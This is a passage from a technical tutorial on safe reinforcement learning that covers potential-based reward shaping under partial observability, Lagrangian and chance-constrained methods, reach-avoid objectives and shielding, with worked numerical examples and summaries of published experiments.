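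In the one-door tiger problem with a penalty of 100, the designer could set the potential of a belief to the value of opening the better door immediately. This value is −45 before any sound, −6.5 after one sound and 6.7 after two sounds that agree. With no discounting, the two agreeing sounds would bring shaping rewards of 38.5 and 13.2, so the agent would be rewarded for listening before it had ever opened a door. The potential becomes zero when the agent opens a door, so the shaping rewards for the whole episode add up to 45 whatever the agent did.

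The entropy reward discussed earlier almost has this form. Rewarding each reduction in entropy with a weight of 100 is equivalent to a potential of −100 times the entropy, except that the potential isn't set to zero when the agent opens a door. The leftover potential is 2.6 higher at a lead of four than at a lead of three. This outweighs the loss of about 1.0 in task return, so the agent listens longer than it should. Setting the final potential to zero would restore the original best lead.

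The leftover term is useful for planning ahead. *Potential-based reward shaping for finite horizon online POMDP planning* (Eck, Soh and colleagues, 2015) adds belief potentials to planners that have time to look only a few steps ahead. At the planner's horizon, the potential stands in for the rewards beyond it, and a potential of zero there would have no influence on the plan. Grześ notes that the paper's guarantee therefore holds only in the limit as the horizon grows. A designer who copies a potential from a planner to a training reward has to set it to zero at the end of the episode.

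### Potentials that use the true state

Computing a belief is often impractical, but in a simulator the potential can use the true state instead. The telescoping argument still works, because the shaping terms cancel along each trajectory whatever the agent observes. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves invariance for potentials that depend on arbitrary variables, as long as the agent's current action does not affect the expected value of the two terms left after cancellation. A true-state potential that is zero at the end of the episode meets this condition, because the agent's current action cannot change the state it is already in. Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all history-based policies, including those with little memory.

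This does not prevent the leak described earlier, where an agent that receives its latest reward as an input uses that reward as a sensor. The proof compares policies that have the same inputs with and without shaping, but here shaping changes the information in the inputs.

A true-state potential can also be a poor guide. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be in either of two cells, and moving east gives a shaping reward of 10 from one cell and −10 from the other. The average is zero, so the shaping reward adds noise without guiding the robot. Looking for a landmark would resolve the uncertainty, but it doesn't change the true position, so it brings no positive shaping reward. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 500, each look gives a shaping reward of −5, five times the step cost in Obstacle. The agent recovers this amount later in the episode, but an untrained agent may stop looking before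 it learns that.

### The same best policy, but different learning

Invariance means that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that it helps an algorithm find that policy. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same learning updates as an unshaped agent whose initial action values are higher by Φ(s), so choosing Φ amounts to choosing the agent's first guess at those values. Bahrpeyma adds that the proof covers agents that store a separate value for each state and action and does not automatically extend to neural networks.

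Even an ideal potential can fail if it doesn't suit the agent's initial values. Müller and Kudenko trained agents on a 25-by-25 grid, using the true optimal value of each state as its potential. This gives the best actions a shaped reward of exactly zero and all others a negative one. With initial action values of −1 or 1, the agents had not converged after 100,000 training steps. At −1, the first mediocre action the agent tries looks better than all the untried ones, so the agent keeps repeating it. At 1, every untried action looks attractive, so the agent has to try them all. With initial values of zero, the agents learned quickly but unsteadily. A shift of only 0.01, so that untried actions looked slightly worse than the best ones, removed the unsteadiness.

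Müller and Kudenko therefore recommend adding a constant to the potential of all non-terminal states to match the initial values. This can cause problems in safety-critical tasks. The potential must still be zero at the end of an episode, so the shift creates a large positive or negative shaping reward on the last step of every episode. An untrained agent may then try to end episodes quickly, even by failing, or avoid ending them, even by reaching the goal.

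Bahrpeyma reviews cases where the potential changes during training, for instance because the algorithm learns it. The best policy stays the same if the agent receives γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_old(s), which uses the old potential for the state it leaves and the new one for the state it enters. Many algorithms also learn from stored experience, where it is easy to mix up the versions. Suppose two neighbouring states had potentials of 10 and 11 when the agent moved from the first to the second, and training has since doubled both. With γ = 0.99, the original shaping reward was 0.89, and recomputing both terms gives 1.78. If the program updates only the potential of the state entered, the result is 11.78, which is far too large. Recomputing both terms avoids this error, but the rewards still change as the algorithm learns from them, and the theorem does not guarantee that learning will be stable.

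Preserving the best policy can also remove the benefit of an extra reward. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several policy-preserving methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards. One gives the agent bonuses for exploring and subtracts them all on the last step of the episode. None of the existing methods did better than the original exploration bonus, which can change the best policy. Their own method, which corrects the bonus only where it would change which action is best, did better.

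### Safe margins and near misses

Designers also use extra rewards to warn the agent about danger. Suppose that one close pass in 50 ends in a collision with a penalty of 1000. A close pass then has an expected penalty of 20, but the agent receives no penalty 49 times out of 50. A near-miss penalty of 20 on every close pass has the same average, but it is immediate and doesn't vary. If the designer also keeps the collision penalty, the expected total becomes 40, so the agent will accept a detour twice as long to avoid a close pass.

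The designer can provide the warning without changing the best route by using a potential of −20 near the hazard and 0 elsewhere. With no discounting, the agent then gets −20 when it enters the area near the hazard and +20 when it leaves. If it crashes, it also gets +20 on the last step, because the potential returns to zero. This cancels the −20 from entering, so the agent gains nothing overall from the shaping when it crashes. Removing the final +20 would raise the effective failure penalty by 20.

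If the designer wants the agent to keep a larger distance, a potential-based warning is unsuitable. Hao's robot arm kept clear of the pillars because its closeness penalty made longer paths better. The same penalty in potential-based form would have left the shorter, closer path optimal. The designer therefore has to decide whether the extra distance is part of the goal or only a hint for learning.

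A reward for every step inside a safe margin encourages waiting, as a survival reward does. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by putting the incentive into the training objective instead of the step reward. If x is the amount by which the policy's expected safety cost exceeds its limit, the objective subtracts η times

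x if x ≥ 0, and α(e^(x/α) − 1) if x < 0

where η and α are positive settings. Above the limit this is an ordinary penalty. Below it the expression is negative, so subtracting it rewards the policy for being safe, but the reward levels off. With α = 0.5 and η = 1, the incentive is 0.09 when the cost is 0.1 below the limit, 0.43 when it is 1 below and 0.50 when it is 10 below. The policy gains something by staying clear of the limit but almost nothing by becoming extremely cautious.

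Hazra and colleagues illustrate the danger of a larger incentive with a robot that has to reach a rock across a pond. If the robot gains too much by avoiding the water, it never reaches the rock. The incentive can be as large as ηα, so the same failure can occur here if an idle policy loses less than ηα in task reward. Their worst-case bound on the loss in performance also grows with α. In tests with four simulated robots that had to run fast without breaking a speed limit, their method achieved good returns while keeping the cost within its limit. Two competing methods achieved higher returns on two of the robots but had trouble staying within the limit.

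### Two kinds of shaping for a safety rule

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) compares two shaping rewards for learning to obey a safety rule. The agent has a task policy and a backup policy, which takes over when the task policy's next action is too risky. The backup policy learns to minimise the probability of ever breaking the rule. An automaton, a small machine with a fixed set of states, tracks how close the agent is to a violation.

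The test environment was a 15-by-15 grid where a random action replaced the agent's own with probability 0.1. The agent could see its position. Each time it reached a coloured cell, it earned a reward of 1 and restarted from a random starting cell, for 250 steps in total. The rule required an agent entering a cell of a certain type to stay there for one more step. Goodall and Belardinelli say in one place that this rule's automaton has 22 states. In another, they give it 4 states and attribute the 22 to a stricter rule with a ten-step deadline, so it is unclear which rule they tested. They trained each version ten times.

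Both shaping rewards add γv(q′) − v(q) to the safety cost, where q and q′ are the automaton's states before and after a step. They differ in the score v:

- **Distance to violation:** v is higher for states closer to a violation, so the agent incurs a cost for approaching one.
- **Distance to the start:** v is the number of automaton steps needed to return to the initial state, so the agent incurs a cost until it has completed its obligations.

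| Learning method | Distance to violation | Distance to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy with backup policy | Slightly unstable, ended with a suboptimal policy | More stable, reached the best policy |
| Single policy with a fixed penalty weight | Collapsed to a safe policy that earned no reward | Improved both safety and return |

Goodall and Belardinelli show these outcomes as learning curves, without giving final numbers. In their main experiments without shaping, the version with a backup policy had a mean return of 22.0 and obeyed the rule in 97.8% of episodes, while the single-policy version had a mean return of 22.7 and obeyed it in 94.9%.

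The collapse occurred in the method that subtracts the safety cost, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the task reward. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute it to the difficulty of tuning that weight, since small changes in the cost can upset its balance with the task reward. The weight was 10 in this environment, so a shaping cost of 0.5 would cancel the reward for five coloured cells until the agent learned that it would get that amount back later.

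The more successful score does not strictly satisfy the conditions for invariance. The proof requires potentials to be finite and to return to zero at the end, but this score is infinite in the states that represent a violation. The infinite value acts as an extra penalty for failure, which may explain part of the improvement in safety.

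## When should safety be a constraint instead of a penalty?

In Goodall and Belardinelli's experiment, a penalty weight that had worked without shaping made the agent abandon its task once shaping changed the costs. With a constraint, the designer decides how much cost is acceptable, and the training algorithm finds the weight.

The usual model for constrained reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, which gives each state and action a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward. The agent maximises the expected return J(π) while keeping the expected cost J_c(π) within a budget d. If c is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting, J_c is the probability of failure and d is the highest acceptable probability.

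### The Lagrangian method

The most common solution, which Kushwaha and colleagues describe, combines return and cost in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The number λ, which is never negative, is called the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one that maximises the expected sum of r − λc. When c marks failures, this is the ordinary reward with a failure penalty of P = λ. The algorithm adjusts this penalty during training:

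1. Train the policy for a while on the reward r − λc.
2. Run the policy and estimate its expected cost J_c.
3. Replace λ with max(λ + η(J_c − d), 0), where η is a learning rate.
4. Return to step 1 with the new λ.

The penalty rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls while the policy stays below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint.

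In the earlier choice between a quick route, which fails 10% of the time, and a slow one, which fails 1% of the time, the slow route is better when the penalty λ exceeds about 212. Suppose the budget is a 5% chance of failure, λ starts at 200 and the step size η is 100. The agent takes the quick route, whose failure rate exceeds the budget by 0.05, so each update adds 5 to λ. After three updates λ is 215 and the agent switches to the slow route. Its failure rate is 0.04 below the budget, so the next update lowers λ to 211 and the agent switches back.

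The agent never stops switching. It takes the quick route in four of every nine updates, so its failure rate averages exactly 5%. But the policy at any one update fails either 10% or 1% of the time, and the designer gets whichever policy is in place when training stops.

Real policies change more gradually, but they oscillate too. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that oscillation and overshoot lead agents to violate their constraints during training. The ordinary update uses only the accumulated excess cost. They added terms for the current excess and for how fast the cost is changing, as engineers do in industrial controllers. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller that includes both earlier updates as special cases. The benefit of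 such controllers may depend on the task. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between Stooke and colleagues' controller and the ordinary update, even after much tuning.

Solving for the best multiplier exactly would make the switching worse. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for a fixed policy with mean cost c and budget d, the multiplier's objective is λ(d − c), which is linear in λ. The best λ is therefore zero whenever the policy is below its budget and the highest permitted value whenever it is above. Adding a quadratic term to the objective makes the best λ vary continuously with c.

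The Lagrangian method also has settings of its own. According to the *Lagrangian Methods* page in the documentation for OmniSafe, a safe reinforcement learning library, a high starting value or learning rate for λ can lead to low reward, and a low one to violations. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) notes that results depend crucially on the multiplier and that there is little evidence on how well automatic updates work.

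Choosing a fixed multiplier by hand is no easier. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested values from 0.3 to 1000 in five tasks to find the highest one before the agent's return fell below 75% of its unpenalised level. That value was 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

### Why no fixed penalty can enforce a risk budget

When the budget allows some risk, the designer can't just use the Lagrangian method to find the right penalty and then write it into the reward. An example from Massiani and colleagues shows why.

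Suppose an agent starts in a safe state. It can stay there forever for no reward, or take a risky action that earns a reward of 1 but leads to certain failure one step later. The discount factor is 0.1, and the discounted risk must not exceed 0.01. If the agent decides only once, at the start, and takes the risky action with probability θ, its return is θ and its discounted risk is 0.1θ. The best policy within this limit therefore has θ = 0.1 and a return of 0.1.

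With a failure penalty of p instead of the budget, the agent maximises θ(1 − 0.1p).

| Penalty p | Score at θ = 0 | Score at θ = 0.1 | Score at θ = 1 | Best θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | any |
| 11 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.1 | 0 |

With a penalty below 10, the agent always fails, and with a penalty above 10, it never takes the risk. At exactly 10, every θ has the same score, including the desired 0.1 and the disastrous 1, so a learning algorithm could converge to any of them. Changing the budget would not help to select one, because the critical penalty is 10 for every budget that binds.

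This happens even though strong duality holds. Strong duality means that the best score under the right penalty, plus the penalty times the budget, equals the best return of the constrained problem. Here that gives 0 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is correct. Knowing the right penalty is therefore enough to calculate the best achievable return, but not to find a policy that achieves it.

Under a budget of zero, by contrast, only θ = 0 is acceptable, and any penalty above 10 produces it. Massiani and colleagues explain that a sufficiently large penalty works for zero risk because a zero-risk constraint applies to each trajectory separately. The constraint removes the actions that lead out of the viability kernel, leaving an ordinary decision problem, which has a best policy that does not randomise.

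With a positive budget, the best policy may have to randomise. In the two-route example, it randomly takes the quick route in 44% of episodes, which uses up the 5% budget and gives a return of −11.6 before any penalty, compared with −20.1 for always taking the slow route. An operator who does not want a machine to choose the more dangerous route at random can restrict the agent to deterministic policies, at some loss of return.

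*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses the switching instead of suppressing it. The paper proves that in some constrained problems no weighted sum of the rewards produces the best policy. Its agent receives the current multiplier as an input, and the multiplier continues to change after training. A delivery robot of this kind could alternate between the two routes and meet its budget over many trips. The approach is much less useful if the first failure destroys the robot, because there are no later trips to offset it.

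### The failure reward still matters under a constraint

A designer who adds a constraint may leave the old failure penalty in the reward, or set it to zero on the assumption that it no longer matters. *No More Hand-Tuning Rewards* (Van Havermaet, Khaluf and Simoens, 2021) shows that either choice can select the wrong policy. In its grid example, each step has a reward of −1 and some cells may end the episode in failure. Three routes satisfy the constraint, which requires only a 10% chance of survival. The designer wants the middle route.

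| Reward on failure | Riskiest route | Middle route | Safest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **−3** | −3.8 | −8 |
| −10 | −11.75 | **−4.8** | −8 |
| −100 | −90.5 | −13.8 | **−8** |

Based on the returns, the riskiest route fails 87.5% of the time and the middle one 10% of the time. With a failure reward of 0, the riskiest route is best because failing early avoids further step penalties. With a failure reward of −100, the agent takes a needlessly long detour. The middle route is best only for failure penalties between about 1 and 42, and the designer needs to know the routes' returns and risks to find that range.

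Their remedy, masked constrained policy optimisation, removes the failure reward from the training signal. It also discards the errors in predicted rewards caused by a failure ending the episode early. The agent then learns as though the task had continued, and only the constraint limits its risk. They compared it with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which keeps each policy update small and checks its estimated cost against the limit.

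In a navigation task with a dangerous lake, CPO became more cautious than the constraint required when the failure reward was −500, and avoided all risk when it was −5000. The masked version performed equally well in both cases. In a second task the failure reward was 0, and CPO learned to seek out failure as far as the constraint allowed. The masked version found shorter paths at much lower risk. Van Havermaet and colleagues required survival probabilities of only 10% or 20% in these tasks because they expected the largest differences there, so the results are weak evidence about tasks that require 99%.

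### Expected-cost constraints when the state is hidden

In a POMDP, the standard constraint limits the expected cost from the initial belief. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) shows that an agent can satisfy this constraint and still behave in ways few designers would accept.

In one example, a rover can go through either of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but is rocky with probability 0.5, and driving over rocks damages the wheels at a cost of 10. The rover's sensor detects the terrain correctly 80% of the time. The budget for expected cost is 5.

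If the sensor indicates rocks, the probability of rocks rises to 0.8 and the expected cost of tunnel A is 8. If it indicates clear ground, the expected cost is 2. Both readings are equally likely, so a rover that always takes tunnel A has an expected cost of 5 at the start, which just meets the budget. Half the time, it drives into a tunnel that is probably rocky, even though a route with a lower expected cost is available. The budget allows this because the low expected cost after a clear reading offsets the high expected cost after a reading of rocks. Ho and colleagues call this behavior "stochastic self-destruction".

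They replace the single constraint with one for every history the agent may encounter. The expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come must stay within the original budget. The agent can track this through a remaining budget:

d_next = (d_now − C(b, a)) / γ

where C(b, a) is the expected cost of action a under belief b. After a "rocks" reading the rover still has its full budget of 5, so it may not take an action with an expected cost of 8. The best policy under these constraints never needs to randomise, provided that some policy satisfies them.

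Ho and colleagues compared their planner with one that applies only the initial constraint. A run counts as a violation if the expected cost so far exceeded the budget at any point.

| Task | Initial constraint only: reward | Violations | Constraint on every history: reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 | 51% | 10.00 | 0% |
| Tiger problem with costs | −1.69 | 75% | −5.75 | 0% |
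| Rock sampling, smaller version | 11.98 | 41% | 11.77 | 0% |
| Rock sampling, larger version | 10.78 | 36% | 6.61 | 0% |
| Larger tunnel task | 1.61 | 50% | 1.03 | 0% |

The first planner was not designed to avoid violations of this kind, so the zeros in the last column are less surprising than how much reward is sometimes lost to achieve them. Part of that loss may come from the search, which was limited to 300 seconds per task. Replanning at each step with the remaining budget was not a reliable alternative. It removed the violations in the simplified cave but reduced the reward to 6.12, and in another rock-sampling task it raised violations from 51% to 78%.

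The stricter constraint still permits accidents, because a rover may hit a rock even when it has good reason to expect clear ground. A constraint on the worst possible outcome would forbid such accidents too.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) also applies an expected-cost constraint to an agent that receives only camera images and learns a compact description of the hidden state to use as memory. The agent estimates cost from this description, so histories with the same description get the same cost estimate, even if one is more dangerous. Using a constraint instead of a penalty doesn't remove this limitation.

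### Limits on the probability of failure

A chance constraint limits the probability that a failure ever occurs, given the initial belief. It suits industries such as aviation, which already express safety requirements as failure probabilities. It can also give the designer finer control over the failure rate. In the tiger example, a designer who wanted a rate of 0.2% could get only 0.55% or 0.097% by changing the penalty. Under a 0.2% limit, the best policy opens a door at a lead of three in about 23% of episodes and waits for a lead of four in the rest. If the designer rules out randomness, the agent always waits for a lead of four.

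Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, train a network that takes a summary of the belief and estimates the future return, the best action and the probability of a later failure. A tree search then looks ahead from the current belief. If an action has an immediate failure probability p and leads to a belief with a later failure probability p′, its total is

p + (1 − p)p′

The search can also discount the second term. It chooses the most promising action whose estimated total for that term is below a threshold. It applies this test at every belief it considers so, unlike with the rover, low risk after one observation does not directly offset high risk after another.

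The threshold starts at the designer's limit Δ. When an explored action's estimated risk is above the threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − Δ), where η is a step size. Otherwise it falls by ηΔ. For a limit of 1%, each rise is 99 times as large as each fall. The algorithm also keeps the threshold at or above the lowest estimated risk, so at least one action is always available.

Moss and colleagues compared this planner with an otherwise similar one that used a failure penalty. In their main test, an agent on a line has to stop near the origin but can locate itself accurately only near a light some distance away. As in the tiger problem, the agent has to gather information before it commits. They tried penalties from 10 to 1000, with 100 as the standard value. Some performed well, but none combined return and safety as well as a constraint with a 1% limit.

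| Task | Failure limit | Failures | Return | Failures with a fixed threshold | Return with a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping near the origin | 1% | 1% | 13.07 | 66% | 27.47 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 1% | 0% | −0.74 | 3% | −1.00 |
| Underground CO₂ storage | 5% | 5% | 2.62 | 69% | 6.18 |

Each figure comes from 100 runs, which is too few to confirm a 1% limit. One failure in 100 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of about 5%.

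As the last two columns show, the agent exceeded its limit in all three tasks when the threshold was fixed instead of moving. This is probably because the search sometimes finds no action with an estimated risk below 1%, and the rule then gives the agent no basis for choosing the least dangerous one. The moving threshold avoids this by temporarily permitting more risk, so the designer's limit is a target rather than a guarantee. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the network's estimates can also cause deviations from the limit.

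### Requiring success as well as safety

A limit on failure still allows an agent to stay where it is, whereas a reach-avoid constraint requires it to reach its goal without entering an unsafe state, with at least a given probability. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) minimises a running cost, such as energy use, under this constraint. From states where no policy can attain the required probability, the agent instead tries to raise its probability of reaching the goal safely.

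Their algorithm learns a value V for each state from the rule

V(x) = max{ h(x), min{ g(x), γ · E[V(x′)] } }

where E[V(x′)] is the expected value of the next state. The function h is M in unsafe states and −M elsewhere, for some positive number M, while g is −M at the goal and positive elsewhere. A run that reaches the goal safely after T steps contributes −MγᵀM⁻¹ · M, or simply −M multiplied by γ to the power T. If V is negative, −V/M is a lower bound on the probability of success.

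For long tasks, the bound is too low. With γ = 0.99 and a goal 100 steps away, an agent that always succeeds has a bound of only 0.37. Pan and colleagues therefore divide the bound by the average discount over successful runs, which the algorithm also learns. The resulting estimate is more realistic but may now exceed the true probability of success.

They tested the method on simulated robots and vehicles that observed their full state. With a required success probability of 0.5, it generally had lower costs than agents with a fixed multiplier or a conventional cost constraint, and it succeeded at least as often. On a hopping robot with 10% noise in its actions, it succeeded 94% of the time. The method tends to exceed the required probability because it removes conflicts between lowering the cost and raising the success probability, so each update improves both.

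The requirement therefore works more like a tuning parameter than an exact limit. With the requirement set to 0, the hopping robot barely moved. Between 0.1 and 0.7, it reached the goal reliably at moderate cost. Above 0.7, the cost rose sharply with little further gain in success, because noise made some failures hard to avoid.

*Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) avoids the multiplier by replacing the sum of rewards and penalties with a minimum. For an agent that must reach a goal and also stay safe afterwards, the score for a run is the smaller of its best reward and its worst safety margin. This score is positive only if the agent reached the goal and never touched a hazard, so a large reward cannot compensate for a collision as it can in a sum.

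With this score, the best action can depend on the agent's history even when the agent observes the full state. A robot next to a minor hazard should cross it if it hasn't yet reached the goal on the other side, and keep away if it has. Sharpless and colleagues therefore add the best reward and worst margin so far to the agent's inputs. With little tuning, their method outperformed Lagrangian methods on several control tasks, but their theory assumes deterministic dynamics.

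### Where penalties do well

A fixed penalty needs no cost estimates, multiplier or second learning rate, and it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. Massiani and colleagues cite results on Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated navigation tasks, in which penalty methods satisfied the constraints and outperformed CPO. In *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark, Lagrangian methods were the safest overall, ahead of CPO-based methods, though they struggled to earn reward with robot arms. The Lagrangian methods adjusted their penalties during training, so the GUARD result supports adjustable penalties more than fixed ones.

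A fixed penalty is easiest to justify when the acceptable risk is zero and the agent can avoid failure. A large enough penalty then has the same best policy as the constraint, whereas the Lagrangian method can raise its penalty but never lower it. This is because, with d = 0, each update adds ηJ_c, which is never negative, to the multiplier. Failures early in training therefore leave the agent with a permanently large penalty. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the cost limit on Safety Gym from the usual 25 to 0 and found that Lagrangian methods could no longer earn a reasonable reward. The paper attributes this to unstable training, which may be partly due to the multiplier being unable to fall.

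Penalties can also enforce a limit on each episode if the agent knows how much of its cost budget it has used. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and penalises episodes that exceed the limit. It proves that a large enough penalty yields a policy that satisfies the expected-cost constraint. *Saute RL* similarly adds the remaining budget to the state and uses it to reshape the objective. Its comparison on a simulated driving task also shows that an average can hide large differences between episodes.

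| Method | Task score | Mean safety cost | Cost exceeded in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 2.96 | 19.9 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.8 | 73 |
| Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.7 | 64 |
| Lagrangian with the controller of Stooke and colleagues | 2.91 | 13.7 | 83 |
| Budget in the state | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 |

The controller lowered the mean cost, but its bad episodes were the most severe. Keeping the budget in the state nearly eliminated both, for a slightly lower task score. However, Pan and colleagues found the same method far too conservative in tasks where every step adds to the cost. The method also requires the agent to know how much of the budget it has used. A rover that cannot sense wheel damage would have to estimate this from its belief.

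Unlike a constraint, a penalty discourages risk even below the limit. Suppose one route fails 1% of the time and another, one step shorter, fails 4% of the time. With a completion bonus of 10, a step cost of 1 and a 5% limit on failure, an agent with only the constraint takes the shorter route, accepting three more failures per hundred trips to save one step on each. Adding a failure penalty above about 23 would make it take the longer route. A designer can therefore combine a penalty that reflects the harm of a failure with a constraint that sets the highest acceptable risk.

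## How does a shield work when the state is hidden?

With a penalty or a constraint, the training algorithm learns how dangerous an action is from the failures that follow it. A shield instead uses a model of the task to remove actions that could lead to failure before the agent chooses. If the model is correct, the agent makes no fatal mistakes, even in its first episode.

### From possible states to permitted actions

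The shield enforces a reach-avoid specification, which requires the agent to reach a goal state with probability 1 and enter a bad state with probability 0. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) calls a belief winning if some policy satisfies the specification from that belief onward. The winning region is the set of all winning beliefs.

Whether a belief is winning depends only on its support, because an action that could be fatal in any possible state carries some risk, however unlikely that state is. The shield therefore tracks only the support. To test an action, it takes three steps:

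1. Find every observation that could follow the action from any state in the support.
2. Compute the new support for each of these observations.
3. Permit the action only if all the new supports are in the winning region.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) stores only the winning region and runs this test each time the planner considers an action, instead of listing the permitted actions for every support in advance.

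### One step in a small maze

Junges and colleagues use a maze of eleven cells as an example. The goal is cell 10, and cells 9 and 11 are bad.

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | | 7 | | 8 |
| 9 (bad) | | 10 (goal) | | 11 (bad) |

The agent moves one cell at a time and observes only which directions it could move in next. Cells 6, 7 and 8 look alike to it because each is open to the north and south. Cells 9, 10 and 11 also look alike.

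Suppose the agent knows only that it is in cell 6, 7 or 8. Moving south would lead to cell 9, 10 or 11, so the new support would be {9, 10, 11}. The shield blocks this move because two of those cells are bad. Moving north would lead to cell 1, 3 or 5. These cells all look different, so the agent could tell which one it was in, and the new support would be {1}, {3} or {5}. The shield permits this move because the agent can reach the goal from any of the three.

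If the agent then sees openings to the west, east and south, it must be in cell 3. It can go south to cell 7, and from there the shield lets it continue south to the goal. Cell 7 looks the same as before, but the history now rules out cells 6 and 8.

Ruling out states never removes a permitted action, because every subset of a winning support is also winning. This gives the agent a reason to investigate even if investigating earns no reward. Carr and colleagues show a run of the Evade task in which the shield blocked moves south and east, and the agent scanned the grid, which narrows down where the pursuing robot could be.

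### Computing the winning region

The six-by-six Obstacle grid has 37 states but about 1.1 billion supports, because each additional cell that looks like the others doubles the number of supports.

Junges and colleagues avoid listing them all. They use a solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy a set of logical conditions, to find a simple policy that reacts only to the current observation and wins from some supports. They add these supports to the region, treat them as further goals and run the solver again. In the maze, no such simple policy wins from {6, 8}, because the agent has to go north from cells 6 and 8 but south from cell 7, and the three cells look alike. But once the solver finds a winning policy from cells 1 and 5, an agent in cell 6 or 8 can go north once and then follow that policy.

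| Task | States | Supports | Winning supports found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1.1 billion | 41 million | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 8 × 8 | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 30 s |
| Evade, 6 × 6 | 4,232 | 110 million | 100 million | 142 s |
| Intercept, 7 × 7 | 4,705 | 64 billion | 92,000 | 116 s |

In Intercept, the agent has to catch a robot before it leaves the grid, and only about one support in 700,000 is winning. In Evade, about nine in ten are winning, so the shield often has nothing to block. The method can miss winning supports, which would make the shield stricter than necessary but not unsafe. Junges and colleagues report that it found every winning support on their benchmarks.

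### What the designer has to know

Because the shield tracks only the support, it is the same whether a robot slips on one move in ten or one in a million. The designer only has to know that the robot can slip, not how often.

Suppose a move north in the maze can instead slide the agent one cell south, but the model omits this transition. The shield still permits north from {6, 7, 8}, so an agent in cell 6 may slide into cell 9. If the model included the slide, both moves could end in a bad cell. The support {6, 7, 8} would then not be winning, and no shield could guarantee the safety of an agent that had to move from there.

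An error in the model can also make the support wrong. Suppose the agent always starts in cell 7 in the model, but in reality it sometimes starts in cell 6. When it starts in cell 6, the shield sends it south into cell 9. Some such errors are detectable because the agent makes an observation that no state in the support could produce, which leaves the updated support empty. The designer can have the agent stop when this happens. The error in this example would go undetected because cells 6 and 7 look the same.

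Adding transitions that never occur is less harmful. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield computed from a model with such extra transitions still keeps the agent out of bad states, but it may no longer let the agent reach the goal. For example, if the model includes a door that might open but is actually locked forever, the shield may treat waiting at the door as a way to the goal. To guarantee that the agent reaches the goal, the model must have exactly the transitions that can occur.

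Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that data alone cannot establish that a transition is impossible. A common workaround is to assume a minimum probability for every transition that can occur. If the minimum is 1%, a transition with that probability has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 300 trials of the action, and a 0.004% chance in 1,000 trials. These figures do not hold if the transition's real probability is below the assumed minimum, for example one in a million.

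### What the reward still has to do

An agent with a sound shield never enters a bad state, so it never receives the failure penalty P. Changing P from 10 to 10,000 doesn't change the return of any policy the shield permits. The designer no longer has to find a sufficient penalty, and a large one no longer slows learning.

The shield also rules out deliberate failure, so the agent can only attempt the task or wait. An attempt that always succeeds beats waiting if the completion bonus exceeds the step rewards the agent loses by finishing early. With a step penalty, the agent loses no reward by finishing early, so any positive bonus is enough. With a survival reward of 1 per step, a limit of 100 steps and a ten-step attempt, the bonus must exceed 90. A survival reward can therefore still encourage a shielded agent to wait. Since it also no longer makes the agent safer, the designer can usually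 drop it.

The shield does not ensure that the agent reaches its goal. In the maze, it would let the agent move back and forth between cells 3 and 7 forever. The proof that a shielded agent eventually reaches its goal covers only agents that keep trying every permitted action. An agent that chooses at random among the permitted actions meets this condition, but it can be slow. If the agent is equally likely to start in cell 6, 7 or 8, random choice takes 34 steps on average to reach the goal, while the best policy takes 4.3.

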